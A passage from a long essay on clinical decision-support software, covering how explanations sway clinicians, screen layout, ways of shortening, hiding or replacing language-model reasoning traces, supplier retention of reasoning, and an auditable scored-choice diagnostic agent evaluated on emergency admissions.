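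Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a weak guide to its effect. In the 2023 dosing experiment, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. In the eye-tracking study, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type didn't match how much they had looked at it. The ultrasound study is an exception, since the clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. However, it had only ten participants, and they gave their opinions afterwards.

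Clinicians can like an explanation and still judge the predictions poorly. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. The clinicians liked the simplest explanation best, a list of factors ranked by their effect on the prediction. They agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

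Many doctors underestimate how easily AI output can sway them. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, which interviewed trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Three others admitted that an AI's output had once nearly swayed them too far.

A hospital can survey staff preferences to learn whether staff will tolerate a display, but to learn whether the display is safe, it has to include wrong advice in the test and count how often clinicians follow it.

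### The case against explaining each answer

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that hospitals should stop asking software to explain its individual answers to clinicians. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's answer but not what in that part mattered, so the clinician has to guess, and she usually guesses in the model's favor. The methods that produce explanations are also approximations with errors of their own. She therefore can't use an explanation to determine whether a particular answer is right. They thought hospitals would do better to test the model thoroughly, including on patients from elsewhere, much as medicine accepts drugs that work in trials before anyone fully understands how. They still considered explanations useful for developers and auditors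 looking for faults across many cases.

Later evidence has mostly supported this argument. Nicolson and colleagues quote its call for "rigorous internal and external validation", and they cite work in which some methods produced heat maps that didn't depend on the model they were meant to explain. The JAMA trial's findings were also what we would expect if the argument were right.

Testing shows how a model performs on average, but the clinician is treating a particular patient. The model may have used the wrong weight for that patient or an old blood result, and she may be the only person who can notice. This is a good reason to show her the facts the software used, but a weaker reason to show her an argument. If the alert shows "penicillin allergy on file", a doctor who knows that a specialist has since ruled the allergy out can dismiss the alert without any account of how the model reasoned.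 She also can't check at the bedside whether a displayed reason is the one that produced the advice.

Another reply is that persuasion is useful when the advice is good, since accurate software helps nobody if doctors ignore it. The figures from the 46-physician experiment give a rough estimate of when persuasion helps. Among cases where the physician and the model disagree and one of them is right, let *p* be the share in which the model is right. The physician ends up right in 0.34*p* + 0.92(1 − *p*) of these cases without a supporting citation, and in 0.77*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) with one. The citation therefore improves the physician's accuracy in these cases when *p* is above 0.57.

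If the model is right in clearly more than half of its disagreements with the doctor, showing the doctor persuasive reasons should improve decisions on average, and that share is rising as models improve. But persuasive reasons also make the remaining errors harder to catch. The average also counts all mistakes equally, although some are far worse than others. A hospital might reasonably allow persuasive reasons for a suggestion to order another blood test but not for a drug dose that could kill.

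### Laying out the screen

The system should show its advice first, together with the few findings it depends on and any important information that is missing. Clinicians interviewed by Mingels and Penders wanted advice they could act on, and those in the skin study did best with the prediction alone. Doctors on the simulated ward didn't go back to the chart after seeing an unsafe dose, so clinicians are more likely to notice a finding they ought to check if it appears beside the advice than if it is on another screen. Common sense and the FDA's recommendation support flagging missing data, but it would be worth testing in a trial.

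Showing the model's uncertainty needs more care. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes a trial in which pharmacists checked whether bottles held the right medicine. Those shown the AI's uncertainty rejected more bottles that were correctly filled, even when the AI advised accepting them. Those shown only the AI's verdict tended to rely on it too much, especially when the AI missed an error. Showing uncertainty may make people more sceptical in general without helping them judge when to doubt the AI.

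The longer explanation can go behind a link. Chu and colleagues used a button that opened the explanation in its own window, but they told clinicians to examine it, so their experiment doesn't show how many would have opened it on their own. The better reason for using a link is that clinicians already pay little attention to explanations in plain view, and their need for them varies with experience and with the case. Behind the link, highlighted passages from the patient's notes or a small decision tree seem better than a flowchart. A ranked list of five diagnoses is risky, given how often radiologists followed a wrong first choice.

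Where there is time, the clinician should record her own judgement before the advice appears. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with veterinary radiologists. Some saw the AI's findings straight away, and others only after making a provisional decision. Those who saw the AI's findings first were more likely to anchor on them, though hardly at all for life-threatening findings. They also felt that seeing them first made them faster and more confident, so they may well resist a change. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports a similar result from the skin study, in which people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. The doctors who stopped most of the unsafe sepsis doses had also made their own decisions first, but that experiment had no comparison group that hadn't.

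Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary evidence that suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and did little when they came later. Both findings can be true because early advice has more influence, which helps if the software is usually right and hurts if the hospital is counting on the doctor to catch its mistakes. In the second case, the hospital should let the doctor think through the case before showing the software's advice.

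The software also has to keep the clinician's first judgement from the model until the model has answered. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a clinician's opinion can make a model's advice better or worse. In one of its workflows, the model analyses the case alone, and the clinician then adds her assessment for a joint summary. If the model receives her opinion first, its agreement is no longer an independent second opinion. A separate first judgement is also useful in a later review, and reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's output may affect how jurors view a radiologist.

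The table below applies these choices to two decisions. In the first, a clinician about to sign the amoxicillin prescription has five seconds. In the second, a doctor has five minutes to decide what to do for a man who has been breathless for three weeks.

| On the screen | Five seconds | Five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Nothing extra | A box for the doctor's likely diagnosis and plan |
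| Advice | "Penicillin allergy on file. Choose another antibiotic?" | "Possible heart failure. Consider a BNP test and a heart tracing." |
| Key findings | The allergy, already in the advice | For: swollen ankles, worse when lying flat. Against: no earlier heart disease |
| Missing data | "Dose not checked: no weight." | "No heart tracing on file. Last weight is eight months old." |
| Grounds on demand | "Why?" opens the allergy entry | Links to the note behind each finding, the guideline passage and the model's longer reasoning |
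| Response | "Change" or "Keep" | The doctor confirms or changes her plan and can add a reason |

The five-second warning has twelve words, which take three seconds to read and leave the clinician two to decide. It doesn't need a box for her own judgement, because she recorded that when she chose amoxicillin. The line about the dose matters as much as the one about the allergy, because without it she might think the software had checked everything else about the prescription.

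The five-minute screen shows findings for and against the diagnosis, because listing only supporting evidence would persuade the same way the citations did. The doctor can read all the visible text in well under half a minute. That leaves most of her time for the patient, who can tell her whether his ankles were swollen before he started his new blood-pressure tablets.

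## Shortened, hidden and non-verbal reasoning

A link to the model's longer reasoning is useful only if the model wrote that reasoning out and the hospital can read it. Developers can make a language model answer sooner by having it write a shorter reasoning trace, skip the trace, or do its intermediate work in numbers instead of words. Suppliers can also hide a trace that the model wrote in full, in which case the hospital still waits and pays for the reasoning but can't examine it.

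### Writing a shorter trace

The simplest way to shorten a reasoning trace is to prompt the model to write less. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason at different lengths, from 100 to 600 words, before answering medical questions. Accuracy rose up to about 200 or 300 words and then fell. They also tried telling the model to judge first whether a question needed reasoning, and to answer directly if it didn't. Across four question sets and two models, this took 13% to 45% less time than always reasoning. In the best case, the average time per question fell from 11.8 seconds to 6.6, while accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.8%. The largest loss of accuracy was 2.9 points. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, finished sooner on two question sets even though it wrote slightly more tokens, so shorter output doesn't explain all of the saving.

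This selective method leaves a full trace for some patients and none for others, and the model selects which. Checking for a penicillin allergy looks like simple recall, so the amoxicillin alert might well have no trace. Brief notes, by contrast, can leave out important findings. If a full trace would include both the allergy and a calculation showing that the dose is ten times too high for the child's weight, a short version might include only the allergy. The alert would be correct and a few seconds faster, but a reviewer would not learn that the model had also detected the dosing error.

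Developers can also train a model to be brief. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaThink-Med*, had a model answer each training question several times, and counted the question as easy if the answers were mostly correct and confident. A correct answer to an easy question then earned a bonus for brevity:

bonus = 1 − ρ × (length ÷ average length for easy questions), but never below zero

Here ρ ranges from 0.5 for the least confident answers to 1 for the most confident. A fully confident answer of half the average length earns 0.5, and one of average length earns nothing. Wrong answers to hard questions earn a bonus if they are longer than average, which encourages the model to keep exploring where it is failing.

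Across six medical question sets, the Qwen version's average output fell from 497 tokens to 106, and its accuracy rose by 0.25%. The Llama version's average output fell from 410 tokens to 64, and its accuracy fell by 1.13%. At 80 tokens a second, the shorter outputs save four to five seconds per answer. Rui and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that rewarded brevity without encouraging longer reasoning on hard questions. Both methods collapsed, and the models stopped giving meaningful answers.

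The training produces the shortest record where the model is most confident, so a reviewer would probably have very little to examine when the model is confident but wrong.

Software can also prune a trace. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) removes low-entropy steps, in which nearly every word was easy for the model to predict. On college medicine questions, this cut tokens by 15% to 20%, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.0%. One model kept perfect accuracy on history questions with a similar reduction, so medical reasoning may contain fewer unnecessary steps. Predictable steps can also matter to a reviewer. A sentence that repeats the patient's recorded weight is easy to predict, but a reviewer could catch a wrong weight by checking that sentence against the chart.

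Claims of much larger savings come from outside medicine. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports responses 1.8 to 4.2 times shorter with essentially no loss of accuracy on general reasoning tests. Other methods lose more accuracy. In one comparison on mathematics and general problems, *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) found that cutting about 20% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 2.4% with the new method and 4.3% with an older one. These results may not carry over to a hospital's patients.

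Another option is to limit how many tokens the model may use. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) tested different limits on 15 medical datasets. Accuracy rose quickly up to 256 tokens and slowly after that, and small models gained the most. Suppliers' effort settings have a similar effect. In the eye-care test by Antaki and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote an average of 172 reasoning tokens per question at low effort and 1,087 at high effort. The extra 915 tokens raised accuracy by 1.5 points and would take about 11 seconds to generate at 80 tokens a second.

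An effort setting only guides how much a model reasons, so a strict cap requires a hard token limit. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, warns that a model can reach this limit before it has written any visible answer, and recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A clinician who has five seconds to read a warning and sign can't wait for a model to generate close to that many tokens.

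*CoT-X* (2025) passes one model's medical reasoning to another, and summaries of the finished trace clearly outperformed truncated traces. The most verbose model it used wrote a median of about 3,000 tokens, compared with the 256 to 512 that *CoT-X* treats as practical. The first model still has to write the full trace, so the method saves time only for the second. It also lets a hospital log the full trace and pass on the summary.

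Shortening a reasoning trace can also remove a sign that the answer may be wrong. The review *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes an analysis of the model DeepSeek R1 on clinical cases, in which responses under 5,000 characters were usually correct. Longer ones often reflected uncertainty or an attempt to justify a wrong conclusion. A reviewer could use unusual length to choose cases to check more closely, but not if every trace stops at 300 tokens.

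### Answering first and explaining afterwards

A model can skip the trace altogether, but how much this reduces accuracy varies greatly. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model designed to run on a hospital's own hardware. It scored 41.9 without reasoning and 51.5 with it on HealthBench Hard, a test of health conversations marked against written criteria. On a version for clinicians' questions, the scores were 50.2 and 59.2. The general model that NAVER started from gained less than one point from reasoning on HealthBench Hard, so the benefit seems to depend on training. NAVER did not adjust the scores for answer length, and longer answers may satisfy more of the criteria.

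In other medical evaluations, reasoning helped little or made results worse. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), turning reasoning on gave Qwen models only small gains in accuracy and made them slightly less likely to decline to answer. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-VL, which reads images as well as text. The largest reasoning version did worse in most specialties. In kidney medicine, its rate of complete errors was 31.0%, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary version. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received evidence in stages and could wait for more before giving a diagnosis. With reasoning on, seven models gave a diagnosis too early in 94.1% to 99.7% of runs.

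A fast answer is sometimes more useful than a slower, more accurate one. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested models outside medicine on decisions that stay in force until the next one arrives, such as whether to pause a call recording. Without reasoning, the accuracy of a GPT model called Terra fell from 95.8% to 81.9%, but because its answers came sooner, the decision in force was right 55.5% of the time, up from 52.1%. A related model, Luna, did worse on both measures without reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 89.9% to 43.5%. Something similar could happen with software that watches a deteriorating patient, so a hospital should test its own model with and without reasoning on a live stream of data.

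The software can prompt the model for a rationale after it gives a quick answer, and an 80-token rationale would add about a second. The model's input then already includes the answer, so the model writes a rationale that fits it, whether or not the answer is right.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) defends such rationales. Ten models, some of them non-reasoning, had to justify their diagnoses, and the study scored both the diagnosis and the justification. Over 3,033 responses, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, which the study takes as evidence against superficial pattern-matching. Good diagnoses did usually come with good justifications, but a model could pick a diagnosis from a superficial cue, then use its medical knowledge to write a sound justification, and the scores would look the same.

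A hospital that didn't save a rationale at the time can't recover it by asking the model a week later. The model will write a new one, and the supplier may have changed the model by then.

### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, a language model carries out intermediate steps in its internal numbers. Each run of the model's calculation produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which normally determines the scores for the next token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the choice of token and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. After several such steps, the model writes its answer in words.

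A model trained with Coconut first needs examples with written reasoning. Training then gradually replaces the written steps with latent ones (*Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, 2026). According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a successor called CODI trains a model to give the right answer and to match, at certain points, the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words.

Supporters of hidden reasoning argue that words carry too little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers carries 40,960. *The Latent Space* (2026), another survey, adds that much written reasoning is redundant. A hidden state can also hold several possible next steps at once, and Hao and colleagues found that Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic problems that required a lot of searching.

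*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that latent methods typically use about ten steps. If each step took as long as generating a token, ten steps would take an eighth of a second, which is within HL7's half-second recommendation. A 2,000-token trace would take 25 seconds.

There is no good estimate of how much this would reduce accuracy on medical questions. Researchers have mostly tested latent reasoning on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, often with small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, for example, used models of up to four billion parameters, including GPT-2 (2019). Newer methods are more flexible. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) lets the model choose how many latent steps to take, including none, and *CoLT* (2026) extends the approach to images. CoLT learns from written reasoning but writes none in use, so a hospital that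 bought such a product could at best see the developer's training examples.

Latent reasoning would be easy to store, since ten hidden states of the size in the survey take about 50 kilobytes, much less than a photograph. Interpreting them is harder, and researchers disagree about how far anyone can. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) argues that hidden states have a meaning people can interpret and adjust, and reports that simple edits to them improved performance in models of up to eight billion parameters. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of Coconut and CODI, argues that a visible pattern in the hidden states doesn't by itself explain the answer.

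The second view is safer for a hospital. An edit that improves the average score shows that the numbers matter, but a reviewer can't use it to explain why an alert turned red for one child. Any such analysis would also need the model's weights and a specialist. A related method, Soft Thinking, may be easier to inspect because each step is a weighted mixture of ordinary tokens. A log could, for instance, record one step as 60% "allergy" and 30% "dose". Nobody has yet shown that clinicians or investigators could use such a record reliably.

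Latent steps can also make a run harder to replay. Latent Thought Flow draws each step partly at random, so repeating it exactly would require the original random numbers as well as the original input.

### Training a fast model on a slow one

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller, so it writes each token faster. It can also learn to give the teacher's answers without the long reasoning.

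NAVER used distillation twice. The model Kimi-K3 first wrote reasoning and answers for 50,000 simulated clinicians' questions, and a specialist version of KMed learned from them. NAVER trained other specialists for tasks such as diagnosis. The final student model then wrote its own answers, and at each token a signal from the relevant specialist made the student more or less likely to choose that token again. This combined the specialists' skills in one model, but the specialists and the student were all the same size, so it doesn't show what a slow medical model loses when developers turn it into a fast one.

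Small models aren't always fast. In the test by Antaki and colleagues, GPT-5-nano generated 2,340 reasoning tokens per question at high effort, more than twice as many as the full GPT-5, but was less accurate.

In distillation, the teacher model's reasoning traces concern training cases, so they can't show why the student model gave a particular patient the wrong advice. A reviewer could run the teacher on the patient's notes, but that would show only how the teacher reasons.

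A hospital can often run a small model itself. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) argues for doing this in emergency triage because a model inside the hospital's firewall responds faster and the hospital controls the version. Even if the model wrote no reasoning, the hospital could rerun a case years later with the same weights. For some reviews, that would be more useful than a reasoning trace from a model that no longer exists.

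### When the supplier hides the reasoning

Hiding a trace saves no computing time, because the model still generates every token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge for the full reasoning even if the customer never sees it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the answer starts to arrive slightly sooner if the server doesn't send the reasoning.

Suppliers haven't always done this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. The three companies' current guides, including Google's *Gemini thinking*, describe similar arrangements:

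| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | Not returned | Not returned | Not returned |
| Summary | On request | On request with newer models | On request, and may be empty |
| Encrypted version | On request | With each block of reasoning | With each reasoning step |

The customer can't read the encrypted version, but can send it back with the next message so that the model can continue its reasoning.

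Anthropic uses a separate model to summarize a model's reasoning, and a reviewer can't check the summary against the original reasoning. Summaries can also be missing. A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes this as expected under some conditions, particularly when the model can use other software. JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one summary setting had stopped returning anything. A hospital that relies on summaries should have its software check that each one has arrived.

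Anthropic says several of its models might refuse a request to reveal their reasoning in the answer, and it records such a refusal as "reasoning_extraction". Customers also can't turn reasoning off on some of its models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

#### How long suppliers keep it

Suppliers usually keep customers' data for weeks. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. One of its main interfaces also stores responses for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep conversations by default, except those with its most capable models, which it keeps for 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the standard arrangement is to delete data within 30 days. Both companies may keep data longer if the law requires it, and Anthropic may keep content that its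 safety systems flag for up to two years. Google's guide to Gemini's reasoning doesn't give a retention period.

Some hospitals will want the supplier to keep even less, for privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer "zero data retention", with exceptions, and both have separate terms for American health data. A hospital that chooses zero retention gives up any copy the supplier might otherwise have had after an incident. If the hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud service, the cloud company handles the data, so the hospital would have to ask that company instead of Anthropic.

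#### Could a hospital get it after an incident?

If a patient's injury comes to light six weeks after the advice, the supplier's ordinary logs have probably been deleted. If the hospital saved Anthropic's encrypted block, Anthropic can still decrypt the reasoning, as its servers do whenever a customer sends the block back to continue a conversation. But only the model that produced the block and certain other models can read it, so it may become useless once those models are retired.

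None of the three guides includes a commitment to decrypt reasoning for an investigation. In October 2025, Anthropic invited customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. According to its current guide, no display setting returns the full text. A hospital should negotiate access to the full text before buying and save the encrypted blocks from the first day. The blocks cost little to store, and the supplier may have nothing left to decrypt without them.

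The log can at least record how much the model reasoned. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens. With Anthropic's adaptive setting, an empty reasoning block means the model reasoned but the text is hidden, while a missing block means it skipped reasoning.

#### Why suppliers hide it, and the objections

Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", but doesn't specify the misuse in its guide. OpenAI and Google give no reason in their guides. Competition is a likely reason, because a rival could train its own model on the traces, much as NAVER did with Kimi-K3's. A supplier that spends heavily on training has good reason to prevent this.

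That is a reason to withhold traces from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a hospital investigating an injury. The supplier could release one patient's trace under a confidentiality agreement and reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor.

Customers have also objected to holding records they can't read. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, looked for the model's reasoning in log files on a personal computer and found a 600-character signature and no text. Anthropic holds the key needed to decrypt it. A hospital in this position would have a log that appears to contain the reasoning, but it would depend on the supplier to read it, and the supplier's product may be under investigation.

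Even a full trace may not be faithful, but a hospital that can't see it can't test it.

Hospitals that want the reasoning text can use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, but they then have to run the model and keep the records themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning, as a developer noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. The loss of quality may be small for some tasks. KMed-31B, which NAVER built from an open-weight model, beat every proprietary model in NAVER's comparison on HealthBench Hard, though not on the test of clinicians' questions.

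### What each method leaves

The times below assume 80 tokens a second, except for selective reasoning, where Zhan and colleagues measured the saving.

| Method | Time saved | What survives | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only when the model judges it necessary | 13–45% | A full trace for some answers, none for others | Whoever runs the model |
| Training for short traces | 4–5 seconds per answer | Roughly 50 to 80 words | Whoever runs the model |
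| Low instead of high effort (GPT-5) | About 11 seconds | A token count, with a summary and an encrypted version on request | The hospital, if it saves them, but only OpenAI can decrypt |
| Answering first, with a rationale afterwards | All the reasoning time | A rationale that can't have influenced the answer | The hospital, if it saves the output |
| Latent reasoning | Up to about 25 seconds, with no good medical evidence | Numbers that few people can interpret, if the software saves them | Whoever runs the model |
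| Distillation into a fast model | No clear medical figure | The output, and the weights for a replay | The hospital, if it runs the model itself |
| Hiding the trace | No computing time | Often a summary, and an encrypted version | The hospital can store both, but the supplier holds the key |

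## Scored choices in place of written reasoning

A decision support system can also record scored choices instead of written reasoning. In a scored choice, the model receives a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each one. It answers in a fraction of a second because it writes no text. The log can include the options it rejected as well as the one it picked. If reviewers can work from this record, a hospital may not have to give up auditability to get speed.

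### Readable models and accurate ones

The idea resembles an earlier argument for models that people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build such models instead of attaching explanations to unreadable ones. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so a separate explanation must be wrong in places, and the user can't tell where. People can read the National Early Warning Score directly because the points on the chart are the whole calculation.

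London (2019) argued instead in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that careful testing of a system matters more than an account of its reasoning. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam later took the same position. One of London's reasons was that medicine's theories about why treatments work have often been wrong.

Unlike a points score, a language model can read a CT report, so the newer proposal combines the two. An opaque neural network answers many small questions, and a short set of rules that anyone can read turns the answers into actions.

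### How Decision2Care works

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent of this kind built for emergency and intensive care. Its main model is Jev, made by the company TypeSafe. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe released Jev in early access in September 2026. Researchers call Jev and its competitors "System One" models, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking.

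The agent asks Jev two types of question. One offers a list of options, such as possible diseases, whose probabilities add up to 1. The other asks for the probability that a single statement is true, for example that the patient needs a particular blood test now. A controller, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, runs the work-up:

1. Jev receives the patient's history and a list of possible next steps, such as a physical examination, laboratory tests, imaging or a final diagnosis. The controller carries out the most probable one.
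2. More questions settle the details. For laboratory tests, Jev ranks the groups of tests and then scores each test in a group, and the controller orders those that reach 0.5.
3. The controller adds the results to the patient's record, and the next round begins.
4. Once "final diagnosis" comes out on top, Jev works down the standard classification of diseases from broad chapters to a specific code.

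The log keeps every question, the patient's record at that moment, the probabilities, and the rule the controller applied. An average case took 233 questions, which the software sent in 14 batches.

This record is faithful in one important respect: the controller uses only the probabilities and the rules, which fully determine what it does. A written reasoning trace is not guaranteed to show what determined a system's action.

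The agent chooses treatment in the same way. One patient had appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor. The agent first picked metronidazole with ceftriaxone, and a separate allergy check flagged ceftriaxone as a relative of cefaclor. The check then flagged cefazolin, another relative, before passing metronidazole with ciprofloxacin. A reviewer can see both rejected drugs and why the controller dropped them.

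### Accuracy, time and cost

Bao and colleagues tested the agent on records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 546 emergency admissions and 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes its reasoning and requests as text, which they ran on three language models.

| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 |
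|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over five runs | 86.5% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy compared with Decision2Care | | No significant difference (p = 0.78) | Significantly higher (p = 0.023) | Significantly higher (p < 0.001) |
| Median time per case | 2.2 s | 92.7 s | 92.4 s | 100.1 s |
| Cost per case | $0.0024 | $0.0376 | $0.1266 | $0.1460 |
| Cost of all 546 cases | $1.31 | $20.50 | $69.10 | $79.70 |

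Two of the three text-writing agents were therefore significantly more accurate. Decision2Care made about 28 more wrong diagnoses in 546 patients than the best of them. More than half of the shortfall against those two came from cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. In most of the cholecystitis cases it got wrong, Decision2Care recorded gallstones without inflammation. That may be a weakness of Jev more than of scored choices, because another model in the same controller got 87.8% of cholecystitis cases right, compared with Jev's 77.7%.

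The comparison may also favor Decision2Care. It received the written history directly, and in 164 cases that history included details of what had happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to get the history by questioning a simulated patient, whose instructions limited how much of this information it could reveal.

Saving a minute and a half on a whole work-up would make little difference in a real emergency department, where a CT scan takes much longer. The speed matters more for single questions. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.34 to 0.44 seconds per decision for four such models, within HL7's half-second recommendation. At that speed, repeating a case with one result removed also takes little time.

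The admissions were in the past, so the agent could see only the results of tests that the hospital's doctors had ordered. The records contained reports for 72% of the CT scans it requested and 15% of the MRIs. Bao and colleagues also tried the agent on records from Stanford, but only to predict deaths, so the evidence on diagnosis comes from a single hospital.

### Following a diagnosis through the record

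One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after an operation to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, Jev gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis, which is inflammation of the gallbladder, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of embolism, the correct diagnosis, rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. Doctors reviewing a missed embolism want to know when the team first considered it and what changed their minds, and they can find both in a few lines of this record.

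However, Bao and colleagues got these disease probabilities by putting an extra question to Jev about each saved stage of the case, while the controller had acted on a different question, about what to do next. The probabilities therefore did not steer the work-up, and the sequence from 0.05 to 0.96 is closer to an explanation than to a log of causes. By the end of the work-up, the recorded disease topped the list in 93.3% of runs, but the final code was correct in only 86.5%. In at least 6.8% of runs, a reviewer who looked only at the list would have seen the right disease in first place although the agent's official diagnosis was wrong. The 2.2 seconds don't include the time taken by these extra questions.

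Removing evidence and asking again is a better test of what the diagnosis depended on. Among 37 patients with pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) whose charts included lipase or amylase, enzymes measured to diagnose it, accuracy fell by 54.1 percentage points (20 patients) without those results. Removing any other source of information changed nothing for this group. Across all the diseases, removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points among patients who had one, while removing the physical examination, the vital signs or the routine blood tests lowered it by at most 1.3.

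The agent evidently relies on the tests that guidelines recommend, which is reassuring, but a misleading test result can still lead it to the wrong diagnosis. After each work-up, Bao and colleagues had Jev rate how likely its diagnosis was to be correct. In one run, 265 of the 269 diagnoses rated at least 0.70 were correct. With that cutoff, the other 277 cases, which included 67 of the 71 errors, would have gone to a clinician.

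Each of the four confident errors was traced to a single imaging report in that patient's case, which raised the agent's confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When those reports were removed, the agent got three of the four cases right. The fourth patient had gallstone pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering any pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the patient's lipase result, the agent kept the same diagnosis but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

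One of the four errors may barely count as one. The patient was scanned the day after gallbladder surgery. The agent coded the bleeding described in the scan, while the hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to the operation.

This kind of audit is useful because a hospital could respond by requiring a second reading whenever a diagnosis depends mainly on one report. But four cases are very few, and Bao and colleagues don't report tracing the 67 less confident errors in the same way.

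Repeating a case also has limits. Only 451 of the 546 patients received the same diagnosis in all five runs, so for about one patient in six, an identical rerun could produce a different answer. This variation is not visible in the average accuracy, which stayed between 85.9% and 87.0%.

Little is known about how long people need to read such a record. Three intensive care clinicians reviewed the agent's predictions of death in 72 cases, taking a median of 1.2 minutes per case, and judged 84% of the predictions at least defensible. But they had just spent a median of 3.4 minutes on the same patient, so a reviewer new to the patient would probably take longer.

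### What the probabilities leave out

The log shows which options the model scored but not why it gave one 0.45 and another 0.30. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) write in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* that this kind of output "gives no rationale that a clinician could inspect". The model's internal calculation is as unreadable as any other neural network's.

Designers can partly make up for this by using narrower questions. Suppose the only question is whether to stop the child's amoxicillin, and the model outputs 0.97. The reviewer can't tell whether the allergy or the tenfold dose led to that score. If designers instead use separate questions for whether the record lists an allergy to the drug and whether the dose is too high for the child's weight, the log will hold a score for each problem. It still won't cover a problem that nobody thought to ask about,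 whereas written reasoning might include a note that the recorded weight looks wrong for a four-year-old.

Bao and colleagues point out that a fixed menu can't contain an invented test, which is a real advantage over text. But fixed options cause a similar difficulty, because the right answer may be missing. Madrid-García and colleagues gave several models 70 descriptions of patients with a list of possible diagnoses, and in 18 the correct one wasn't on the list. When they added "None of the above", neither Jev nor GPT-6 Sol, a much larger model that writes text, chose it in any of those 18 cases. Decision2Care is less likely to have this problem with its final diagnosis, which can be any code in the classification, but its treatments come from set lists.

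High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will handle its options sensibly. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested scored-choice models, mostly outside medicine, by shuffling the options and removing correct ones. The most accurate model ranked seventh for reliability, and Jev, one of the two most reliable, ranked sixth for accuracy. Decision2Care held up well when Bao and colleagues changed the order of the options, the wording or the format of the record. Its accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 points across 14 variants.

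### Whether 0.9 means nine times in ten

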